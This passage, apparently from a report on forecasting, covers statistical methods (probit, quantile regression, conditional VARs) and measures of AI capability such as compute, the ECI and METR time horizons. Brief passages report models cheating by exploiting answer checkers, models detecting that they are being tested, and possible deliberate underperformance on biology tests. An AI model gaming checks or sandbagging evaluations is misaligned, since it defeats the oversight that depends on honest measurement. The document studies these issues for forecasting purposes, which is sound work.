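A common defence is that the link between the spread and recessions has changed. Central banks had bought huge quantities of long-term bonds, which lowers long-term rates and can invert the curve even when nobody expects a recession. This may well be right, but Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, gave a similar reason for discounting a flat yield curve in March 2006, and a severe recession began in December 2007. Eight or nine episodes are too few to tell whether the link has changed or the indicator has failed by chance.

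Adding variables doesn't increase the small number of recessions in the data, but it can help in other ways. *Large Bayesian VARs for Binary, Censored and Count Variables* (Chan, Pettenuzzo and colleagues, 2026) puts the hidden recession index into a joint model of 25 monthly US series. The model also accounts for the floor on short-term interest rates, which can't fall much below zero and so may not reflect how weak conditions are. In simulations, the method forecast yes-or-no outcomes better in most settings than a model that treated 0 and 1 as ordinary numbers.

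### Quantile regression: growth-at-risk

A central bank may want to know whether a downturn is coming and how bad it could be. *Quantile regression* estimates how each part of the outcome's distribution changes with the driver. An ordinary regression line tracks the average outcome, whereas a 5% quantile line has about one outcome in twenty below it.

To find the line α + β × driver for quantile τ, the forecaster minimises the total cost of the errors u, each being the actual outcome minus the line:

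cost(u) = τ · u if u ≥ 0, and (1 − τ) · |u| if u < 0

For the 5% quantile, an outcome one point below the line adds 0.95 to the loss, and an outcome one point above it adds 0.05. Raising the line therefore reduces the total loss until about 5% of the outcomes are below it. Repeating the calculation for other values of τ gives the rest of the distribution.

Tobias Adrian, Nina Boyarchenko and Domenico Giannone applied this to the US economy in *Vulnerable Growth* (2019). They forecast growth in gross domestic product (GDP) over the next quarter or year from current growth and a driver, an index of financial conditions that rises when borrowing becomes harder and investors more nervous. They estimated several quantiles from quarterly data for 1973 to 2015, then fitted a smooth distribution through them that was allowed to be lopsided. Economists call the 5% quantile of this distribution *growth-at-risk*,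 and growth has a one-in-twenty chance of falling below it.

The three economists found that the lower tail moved much more than the centre, while the upper tail hardly moved. In an invented example, the 5% quantile of growth is −1% in calm conditions, the median 2.5% and the 95% quantile 6%. When financial conditions tighten, they become −5%, 1% and 5.8%. A forecaster who tracked only the median, and assumed that the distribution had kept its shape, would lower the 5% quantile by the same 1.5 points, to −2.5%, and miss the other 2.5 points of its fall.

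Later work cast doubt on whether anyone can forecast the tail this well. In *When Is Growth at Risk?* (2020), Mikkel Plagborg-Møller, Lucrezia Reichlin and colleagues examined 13 advanced economies using many financial and economic variables. They could forecast average growth to some extent, but their estimates of everything else about the distribution were imprecise. None of the variables predicted tail risk robustly and precisely, and financial variables added little to indicators of real activity.

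Adrian and his co-authors had also tested their forecasts on data outside the fitting sample, and the forecasts held up. But their sample contains 172 quarters, so only eight or nine of them lie below the 5% line, and the US had just six recessions in that time. Using data from 13 countries helps less than it would if their downturns were independent, because the financial crisis of 2008 struck nearly all of them together. In the invented example, a careful forecaster could defend the fall in the median to 1%, but would have much less reason to trust the −5%.

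### Joint time-series models: an assumed oil price

The methods so far start from a measured state of the driver. Economists who want to forecast from an assumed path instead, such as a year of high oil prices, usually use a *vector autoregression* (VAR), which predicts each of several variables from the recent values of all of them.

If the model's random errors are normal, then for given coefficients all the future values together have a joint normal distribution. Let x be the driver's future path, y the outcome's, μ their means in the unconditional forecast and Σ their variances and covariances. If the forecaster assumes the path x*, the outcome has

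mean = μ_y + B(x* − μ_x), where B = Σ_yx Σ_xx⁻¹

variance = Σ_yy − B Σ_xx Bᵀ + B Ω Bᵀ

The matrix B converts a surprise in the driver into an expected change in the outcome. Ω is the uncertainty the forecaster leaves around the assumed path, and setting Ω to zero fixes the path exactly.

This example uses one variable of each kind and invented numbers. Growth has a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 2 points. The oil price has an expected change of zero and a standard deviation of 20 points, and its correlation with growth is −0.3. B is then −0.3 × 2/20 = −0.03. If the oil price rises by 40%, expected growth falls to 2 − 0.03 × 40 = 0.8%. If the forecaster fixes the price rise at exactly 40%, the standard deviation of growth falls from 2 to 1.91 points. If the forecaster expects a 40% rise but keeps the usual 20 points of uncertainty around it, the standard deviation of growth stays at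 2 points. In both cases, the chance that the economy shrinks rises from 16% to about 34%.

Daniel Waggoner and Tao Zha gave the modern treatment of such conditions in 1999. A *hard* condition sets the driver to exact values, while their *soft* condition keeps it within a range, such as unemployment between 4% and 5%. For soft conditions, they simulated unrestricted futures and discarded those that left the range, which wastes most of the computation. Chan and colleagues report that, for a small model with a single range, this method took 80 minutes in one exercise and 459 in another, while their own took one or two minutes. Later economists also call a condition soft if it puts a normal distribution around the path, as Ω does.

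The same technique works outside economics. Phella, Gabriel and Martins (2025), in *Taking the Highway or the Green Road?*, fitted a VAR to eight annual climate series from 1850 to 2023 and imposed different greenhouse-gas paths up to 2050. The temperature forecast was nearly the same as the unconditional one under high emissions and was lower under deep cuts, but only after 2040.

The formula uses correlations, so the forecast depends on why the driver usually moved in the past. Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer (2026) show how much difference this can make in *Conditional projection methods for large-scale Bayesian VARs*. They fitted a VAR to 37 quarterly US series from 1965 to 2025 and imposed oil-price paths for the closure of the Strait of Hormuz during the 2026 war with Iran, taken from a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas working paper. Their model separates ten kinds of *shock*, or unexpected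 change in an underlying cause, such as oil supply, consumer demand or monetary policy.

One version of the forecast allowed any combination of causes to produce the price rise. The most probable combination included an oil shock of about two standard deviations and improvements in finance, investment and consumer confidence. Oil prices have often risen because the economy was booming, and the forecast applied that pattern to a price rise caused by a war. Predicted growth was therefore higher at first than in the unconditional forecast, by one to two and a half points at the peak, and fell below it only after about a year.

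In another version, Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer required the oil shock alone to produce the same prices. The shock then had to be about six standard deviations, because oil shocks explain only about 30% of the unexpected variation in the oil price. When all causes are free to vary, the oil shock supplies about 30% of the rise, so to supply all of it, the shock must be 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as large.

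This time growth was up to about one percentage point lower than in the unconditional forecast. In the severe scenario, inflation peaked at about 5%, two points above the unconditional forecast, and the chance of a contraction was more than one in four. Growth-at-risk fell to between −1.5% and −3.2% across all versions and price paths, compared with −1.3% at worst without an oil scenario. It fell most when the oil shock acted alone in the severe scenario.

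Both versions use the same data and oil prices. An analyst who knows only that oil has become expensive should use the first, which leaves the causes open. An analyst who knows that a closed strait is responsible should use the second, for the same reason that the voter in the earlier example had to ignore a correlation produced by a common cause. To choose between the versions, the forecaster needs knowledge from outside the formula about what is moving the driver.

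Even when the cause is known, the size of the shock is a problem. Under the model's normal distribution, a six-standard-deviation rise should occur about once in a billion quarters. The record therefore contains nothing comparable, and the forecast proportionally scales up the effects of much smaller shocks. Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer measure how unusual each scenario is on a scale from 0.5 (indistinguishable from normal times) to 1 (extreme), and even the single-cause version scores only about 0.65. But their measure spreads the departure from normal over all 940 random terms in the five-year forecast, most of which the scenario doesn't change, so one enormous shock can look mild.

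### Too few independent episodes

A long record can contain little information if each value closely resembles the one before. For estimating the average, n such values are equivalent to only about n(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent ones, where r is the correlation between neighbouring values. Monthly data from 1960 to 1994 give 420 values, but with r = 0.95 they are equivalent to about 11 independent ones. The number of recessions is therefore a better guide than the number of months to how much evidence there is for a recession forecast.

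The two forecasters in the first section disagreed about whether the outcome had a 40% or a 15% probability when the driver was high. Suppose the true probability is 40% and they try to settle this by counting past cases. With six independent episodes of a high driver, the standard error of the observed frequency is 20 percentage points, so they could easily still disagree. With 60 episodes, the standard error falls to about 6 points, which is normally small enough to tell 40% from 15%.

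There are hardly any recorded cases of the most serious AI harms, such as an AI-enabled biological attack, and probit regression breaks down with so few. If the outcome has never occurred, the history is most probable when P is zero for every state of the driver, so the fitted model would imply that the harm is impossible at any level of capability. A more careful calculation gives an upper limit instead. If ten comparable and independent periods had passed without an attack, the probability per period could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level.

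Even those ten periods wouldn't be comparable, because AI capability has kept rising. The Pacific returns to similar temperatures every few years, so hydrologists can find ten past winters that resemble the present one. No earlier year had AI systems as capable as today's strongest, so the past data come only from weaker systems. Forecasters can extend a fitted curve beyond the observed range, but the shape they assume for it then determines the answer.

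The steady rise in AI capability also makes causes hard to separate. While models improved, the number of users grew, defenders acquired better tools and people became more likely to report an incident as AI-related. If harms rise over the same years, a regression on capability alone will attribute the effects of all these changes to capability. Hydrologists can compare years with and without El Niño while dams and farms stay much the same, but AI forecasters have no similar comparison.

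Testing more models doesn't solve this. An evaluator could score a hundred systems in a year, but they would all exist alongside the same attackers and defences, so the year would supply only one observation of how much harm occurred. Countries or industries could provide separate observations if some gained access to a capability much earlier than others. But when a new model becomes available everywhere in the same week, they mostly share one episode, much as the 13 economies shared the crisis of 2008.

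Frequent, smaller harms are more promising for this kind of estimate. Banks and police forces record many cases of online fraud, and criminals in different places may adopt a new tool at different times. If forecasters had reliable dates for when criminals got access to each tool and when they used it, they could estimate how fraud changes with the tools' capability. They couldn't apply that estimate to biological attacks, which require materials and laboratory skills that fraud doesn't.

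## Measuring the state of AI capability

Forecasters measure the state of the Pacific by its temperature. AI capability has no natural unit, so forecasters choose among quite different measurements, such as the computing power used to build a model, its scores on tests, or the share of research tasks it completes inside the company that built it. The right choice depends on the outcome being forecast, since a measurement that helps to forecast next year's models may be nearly useless for forecasting fraud.

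### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is a leading indicator of the driver, AI capability, just as heat below the surface of the Pacific is a leading indicator of El Niño. A company has to install the chips and run them for weeks or months before it has a model to release.

But the same compute buys more capability every year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wrote a model's capability C as

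C = k log F + b

where F is its training compute, k sets how much capability rises with compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Llama, a series of open models from Meta, because models in one family share algorithms and data and differ mainly in compute. On average k was 0.168, while b rose by 0.297 a year among the strongest models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

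A forecaster who applied a 2024 relation to a 2026 model would underestimate its compute in 2024 terms by a factor of about 36. That figure is very uncertain because the yearly factor ranged from 1 to 50 across the three families, so the two-year error could be anywhere from nothing to a factor of 2,500.

Developers of the strongest models also keep their compute figures secret. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) lists 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. All 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed ones had none, including every closed model from 2026.

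### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems, and most benchmarks last only months or a few years before *saturation*, the point at which scores are so near the maximum that the test no longer separates stronger systems from weaker ones. Two models released three years apart may have no informative test in common. The ECI puts them on one scale anyway, using a statistical model that Ho and colleagues describe:

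score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here C_m is the capability of model m and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The slope α_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is S-shaped and runs from 0 to 1, and a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. With a slope of 1, one more unit of capability lifts the score from 50% to 73%. The benchmark saturates at higher capabilities, so the same improvement lifts the score of a model already three units above the difficulty only from 95% to 98%.

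Suppose an old model took only an easy test and a new model took only a hard one, and each scored 50%. A third model took both, scoring 80% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one. If we set the easy test's difficulty at 0 and both slopes at 1, the third model's capability is 1.39, because σ(1.39) is 80%. Its 20% score on the hard test puts that test's difficulty 1.39 above its capability, at 2.77 after rounding. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty, so the old model's capability is 0 and the new model's is 2.77. We can then predict that the new model would score 94% on the easy test.

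The result in this example depends on the third model. If that model had scored 30% on the hard test, the new model's capability would drop to 2.23, even though the new model's own score was the same. Ho and colleagues therefore left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They used 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations of 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They then chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the actual ones. To fix the scale, they gave one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch publishes the index on a different scale, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 has a value of 150.

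Epoch estimates that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

The index measures general ability, so it can mislead about harms that depend on one skill. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. The index partly averages away this coding strength, which would matter to a forecaster worried about hacking. The index also depends on the choice of benchmarks, since splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its weight.

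Faults in the benchmarks also distort the index. In 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and found many faulty tasks in both. If the automatic check rejects correct solutions on a tenth of the tasks, a perfect model scores 90%. In the statistical model, scores approach 100% as capability rises, so the missing tenth would count as a lack of capability. This hardly matters for a model that scores 30%, but it can hide most of the difference between two models near the top. At the other extreme, nearly every model scores close to zero on new, very hard benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think their estimates of these benchmarks' difficulty are somewhat too high.

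The index is also unreliable for spotting a sudden change in the pace of progress. In simulations with a moderate amount of noise, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months if it affected all models. But when the pace had not changed, their method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The paper reported a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

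To produce a reading, METR gives its tasks to skilled professionals and takes the geometric mean of their successful completion times. It then runs the AI system six times on each task, looks for cheating, and fits a curve:

P(success on a task of length t) = σ(β (log h − log t))

The horizon h is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as the ECI's, but uses human time instead of an estimated difficulty.

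A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI systems usually finish them much faster. The people METR hires lack the background knowledge of someone who works with the same code every day, so a two-hour task is what a new employee might do in two hours. The system's chance of success also varies from task to task, rather than being 50% on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded on a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

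The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the horizon is a plausible leading indicator for automated hacking and AI research, but a much less plausible one for harms that require laboratory work.

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily elsewhere. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A link that treats every doubling as an equal step will be wrong over part of its range.

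The trend in time horizons is more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

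A conditional forecast needs today's level of AI capability rather than the trend that people extrapolate. A constant error in measuring that level would do no harm if the forecaster had fitted the link between capability and outcomes to readings with the same error, just as a thermometer that always reads two degrees high can be compared with its own past readings. An error that grows with task length would do harm, and ErnestScribbler suspects there is one because METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, but couldn't check this without more data from METR.

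The test also cannot reliably measure very long horizons. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed people on just five of those; the other times are estimates. When a model succeeds on most of the tasks, the point where its curve crosses 50% depends on a few long ones. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

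In June, METR reported three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The figures differ because of how METR scored runs in which the model cheated, for instance by exploiting the program that checks the answer. Counting those runs as successes rather than failures raises the horizon. METR called none of the three figures robust.

The best models' horizon had been doubling about every 131 days since 2023, so the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is equivalent to about 20 months of progress. If the driver counts as high when the horizon exceeds 24 hours, the two forecasters' link gives a 10% or a 40% chance of the outcome for the same model, depending on the scoring rule.

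METR has since made its suite harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives new results for public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, such as designing a new evaluation of AI systems. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Open-ended tasks are closer to real research, but scoring them takes human judgement, so the results will take longer and be harder to reproduce.

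### Tests in cyber and biology

A forecaster interested in one kind of misuse can use a more direct measure of the skill it requires. For hacking, evaluators use simulated networks called cyber ranges and sets of competition exercises such as Cybench. For biology, the Virology Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory problems. These tests omit most of what else an attacker needs, but they are more closely related to the harm than any general index.

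AI companies combine such results into official risk levels. In November OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity and its High level for biological and chemical threats, as Zvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Levels are convenient for deciding on safeguards but discard most of the information in the results. Two models at Critical have the same reading even if one is twice as dangerous as the other.

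OpenAI also found more signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra that the model could tell when it was being tested. If a model performs differently in tests than in ordinary use, its test results may overstate or understate its capability, and it is hard to tell which. GPT-6.2 Astra's results fell slightly on the tests for the High biological level, and Zvi worries that the drop may be partly deliberate, though he has no direct evidence.

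### AI companies' measures of AI research

Measurements of how well AI does AI research are leading indicators of AI capability, since faster research should produce better models sooner. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, complete research work without help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied greatly by type of work, with agents completing 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

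Unlike METR, OpenAI measures success on whatever tasks its researchers delegate, and the company warns that these tasks may have changed as the models improved. The success rate will understate progress if researchers hand over harder tasks, and overstate it if they learn which tasks to keep for themselves.

Using the same kind of data, Naam finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for faulty tasks and tools. Horizons inferred from the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR timed people who were new to the code, and an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times as fast.

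The companies' task lengths are closer to the outcome in a forecast of how fast AI research will progress. A forecaster of attacks on computer networks might reasonably prefer METR's task lengths, because an intruder also starts without knowing the system.

METR estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress had about doubled, based on the work of four researchers who spent 11 weeks at the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that about 80% of the acceleration could be due to greater use of AI in research. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas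 and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs.

Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Critics also doubt how well METR can check a company on whose cooperation it depends, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026)

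Staff surveys are a poor measure of how fast AI is progressing. Employees with Anthropic's strongest internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, when the company's index was rising about twice as fast as before. Using the survey figure would overstate the speedup by a factor of about six.

| Indicator | Publisher | Latest reading | Outcome it might lead | Known defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
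| Training compute | Epoch AI | None for any closed 2026 model in Costa's sample | Capability of models released months later | Mostly secret for closed models; the same compute buys more each year |
| ECI | Epoch AI | Best score rising 14 points a year | Harms that depend on general ability | One number for many skills; faults in the underlying benchmarks |
| Time horizon | METR | 11.3 to over 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026); longer tasks added in November | Automated hacking; automated AI research | Unreliable above 16 hours before the November update; few measured human times for long tasks |
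| Cyber and biology tests | AI companies and outside evaluators | GPT-6.2 Astra at Critical for cyber and High for biology (November 2026) | Misuse in the same field | Broad levels; models may detect the test |
| AI doing AI research | OpenAI; METR for Anthropic | 46% success on 2–4-hour tasks at OpenAI (October 2026); index growth 1.9 times as fast at Anthropic | Faster growth in capability | Staff choose the tasks; Anthropic's evidence mostly redacted |

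### Readings from older models

An accurate measurement can still understate the state of AI capability if the model tested is not the strongest available. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) compared the ECI of the models in 12,668 academic papers with that of the strongest model that was public at the time of testing. The median paper was 10.45 points behind. At 14 points a year, that is a lag of about nine months, not counting the time between testing and publication.

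Most papers don't give the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor often had to estimate it. In the 746 papers that did give a date, the median gap was 3.52 points, or about three months. Researchers who reported their test dates may have been more careful in general, or the estimated dates may have inflated the larger figure. Either way, a forecaster who takes the state of AI from published studies will usually underestimate it.

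Unreleased models add a further gap. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. According to Zvi, recent internal models helped raise the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. The gap matters more for accidents or theft inside the company than for misuse by the public, who can't use those models yet.

### From readings to a link

Even good measurements are of little use unless enough of them cover the same models on the same scale. Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from public data, found he couldn't without strong extra assumptions, and audited the data instead. The audit is a single-author preprint. Costa selected the 62 systems himself, so the percentages describe his sample rather than AI measurement as a whole.

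In that record, 43 systems had a compute estimate and 26 had a METR horizon, but only seven had both. A forecaster predicting horizon from compute therefore has seven cases, all of them closed models and clustered in time. A line fitted to them can't show whether compute, better algorithms or a change in testing produced the increase in horizon, even if it looks smooth. Treating the missing values as random would add further error, because companies have chosen which ones to withhold.

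None of the 35 open-weight systems in Costa's sample had a measured time horizon. This weakens any forecast that relies on the delay between closed and open models, because estimating that delay requires the same measurement on both. The sample somewhat exaggerates the lack of measurements, since METR measured several open models in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, according to its own log.

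Costa also found that 52 of the 71 substantive quantitative results in his record (73.2%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. If METR's human times are too long, all 52 are wrong in the same direction, and averaging them won't remove the error. Costa calculates that the record is equivalent to only 1.85 equally represented sources. A link fitted to it would have too narrow a confidence interval because the results aren't independent, just as 420 months of economic data contain only a few recessions' worth of information.

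Changing a test can also change its scale. In January 2026 METR replaced version 1.0 of its suite with version 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The ratio of GPT-5's horizon to GPT-4's rose from 16 to 59, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

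Costa compared the logarithms of the two sets of horizons for seven models and found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplied every horizon by the same factor, a change that a forecaster could easily correct for.

Suppose a forecaster fitted a link to version 1.0 in which each doubling of the horizon raises the probability of some harm by five percentage points. A new model that is four doublings above a reference model on version 1.0 will be about 4.8 doublings above it on the new version. Applied to the new measurements, the old link gives an increase of 24 points (20 to 28 within the confidence interval) when it should give 20. The error grows with the distance from the reference model, so it is largest for the strongest systems. Forecasters need to repeat this comparison for METR's November update.

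The obvious fix is to test many of the same models on both versions. Costa estimates that detecting a slope 10% away from 1 would take about 31 shared models if they were spread out like the original seven, and fewer if evaluators chose models across the whole range. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for version 1.1, partly because some of the others were no longer available. Costa therefore proposes that evaluators run a permanent panel of open-weight models on every new test, since nobody can withdraw weights that are already public.

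He also wants independent groups to repeat the main measurements, and evaluators to report how scores change with the computing power and number of attempts a model gets. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for academic papers, and funding for researchers to use the strongest models. Neither proposal would reveal what companies keep private. OpenAI says companies should have to track and publish indicators of AI speeding up its own development. But a rule that let each company choose its own indicators would give forecasters OpenAI's task success rates and Anthropic's index, with no way to convert one into the other.

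## From general capability to performance on dangerous tasks

A general capability score helps little with a safety decision unless someone can estimate how well a model with that score will perform on a particular task, such as breaking into a computer network. Here, general capability is the driver and the model's score on the task is the outcome. Cases are much easier to collect than for recessions or attacks, because evaluators can run the same task on dozens of existing models rather than wait for events to occur.

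### One curve for many families of models

A *scaling law* is a formula that predicts how a model's performance changes with its size or training compute. Researchers usually fitted each law using three to five models from a single family, because families differ in how much capability they get from the same compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses 77 public models from 21 families at once by replacing compute with a measure of capability calculated from their benchmark scores.

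They tabulated each model's scores on eight benchmarks and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted averages that best account for the differences between models. One of these, the *first principal component*, is close to an overall average of the benchmarks and explained nearly 80% of the variation. Adding two more components, which emphasise reasoning and programming, raised the total to about 97%.

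To predict a model's score on a new task, they used

score = h · σ(β·S + α)

where S contains the model's values on the three components, β gives the weight of each for this task, and α shifts the curve left or right. The highest possible score is h, which was 1 for most tasks, and σ is the S-shaped function used in the ECI. Training compute doesn't appear in the formula, so it also works for closed models whose developers keep their compute secret.

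Ruan and colleagues fitted such curves to 47 weaker models and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. The tasks included some that earlier researchers had called "emergent" because performance seemed to jump from almost nothing to a high level at some model size. With more models in the data, the jump turned out to be a steep but smooth curve. The team could often predict where the curve would rise using only models that scored slightly better than chance. Predictions from training compute were much less accurate.

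The team also published its fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 models released in the meantime. The predictions remained accurate, even for Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than the models used for fitting. There is less evidence for agent tasks. Using data from weaker models, the formula accurately predicted GPT-4's scores on two collections of these tasks, but there were only three predictions to check, two for GPT-4 and one for Claude 2.

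### Using the curve

Suppose models with a general score of 150 solve a hacking task 20% of the time, and those with a score of 156 solve it 50% of the time. An S-curve becomes a straight line when we convert each probability to the logarithm of its odds. The log odds are −1.39 at 20% and 0 at 50%, so each point of general score adds 0.23. A model with a score of 162 then has log odds of 1.39, or an 80% chance of solving the task.

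An error of two points either way in the measured score of 162 would give a forecast range of about 72% to 86%. The same error would give a wider range at 156, from 39% to 61%, and a much narrower one at 170, from 94% to 98%. Precise measurement is therefore most valuable while models are learning to do the task.

That period can be short. If the best score rises by 14 points a year, as Epoch estimates for the ECI, it goes from 150 to 162 in about ten months. An evaluator who tests once a year could find that models usually fail the task one year and usually solve it the next.

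Forecasting from much weaker models is less reliable. Suppose the evaluator only has models with scores of 138 and 144, which solve the task in 3 and 12 of 200 attempts. The curve through those two points gives 82% at a score of 162, close to the 80% above. If the weaker model had succeeded six times rather than three, the curve would give 36%. Ruan and colleagues reduced this problem by fitting curves to results from dozens of models, but evaluators rarely have that many results on a new and expensive test of dangerous capabilities.

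Ho and colleagues fitted a similar curve using only one capability score per model. The curve explained on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. They estimated the capability scores from the same results, so the curve would probably do worse on new models.

They also related their capability score C to METR's time horizon and found

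horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

This explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. OpenAI's o3 score of 2.51 gives a horizon of 108 minutes, close to METR's figure of about 110. GPT-5's score of 2.65 gives 181 minutes, about a third above METR's first measurement of that model and 15% below the measurement from METR's revised tasks.

### A backtest on later models

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested such links with an expanding-window backtest, which uses only older models to predict newer ones, as a forecaster must. They sorted 38 models with scores on six benchmarks by release date and divided them into four groups of about equal size. They fitted their curves to the oldest group and predicted the scores of the second, then fitted them to the oldest two groups to predict the third, and finally to the oldest three to predict the fourth.

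The team compared four predictors of a benchmark score, each with its own S-curve:

- the first principal component of the other five benchmarks
- the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one (the Elo system, which comes from chess, turns the results into ratings)
- training compute
- release date

The root-mean-square error was 0.068 for forecasts from the principal component, 0.080 from Elo, 0.102 from compute and 0.146 from release date. A perfect benchmark score is 1, so an error of 0.068 is a typical miss of about seven percentage points. Forecasts based on a new model's general capability, as measured by the principal component, had less than half the error of forecasts based only on its release date.

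This is good evidence that a measured state helps predict performance, though it exaggerates the difference somewhat because the 38 models included weak ones released late, for which the date is a particularly bad guide. The gap between the principal component and Elo is small for a test with three prediction periods. Elo also has practical advantages, since it doesn't saturate and nearly every leading model has a rating. But a rating only measures a model relative to the others in the Arena, so 1,400 next year may not represent the same ability as 1,400 today.

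The backtest has two limits that matter for safety. Some of the prediction periods were as short as two months, so it shows little about forecasts a year ahead. The six benchmarks also cover skills such as mathematics, science questions and following instructions, which resemble one another much more than they resemble a long attack on a computer network.

In another backtest, Pimpale and colleagues forecast the driver as well. They fitted a straight line from release date or compute to the general capability of the best models, then used an S-curve to go from capability to benchmark score. With release date as the input, the error was 0.082 through the principal component, 0.095 through Elo and 0.125 when they predicted the benchmark directly. With compute, the errors were 0.105 through the principal component, 0.197 through Elo and 0.119 directly.

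The 0.082 comes only from the few models that were the best of their time, so subtracting 0.068 from it does not show how much worse the forecasts get when the driver isn't measured. Release date also predicts much better among these models because weak late models are excluded. The intermediate step probably helps because the team could estimate the S-curve from all models and needed the few leading ones only for the straight line.

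### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then used release date and Elo to forecast how well AI agents would do in January 2026. They made separate forecasts for two levels of *elicitation*, the effort people put into getting the best performance from a model with tools, instructions and extra computing. Elicitation can matter as much as the choice of model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified with the team's simple agent program, and 62.2% with the best public one.

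For January 2026, the paper forecasts scores of 54% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 87% with a lot, though its introduction gives 55% and 85%. The corresponding forecasts for Cybench are 55% and 66%.

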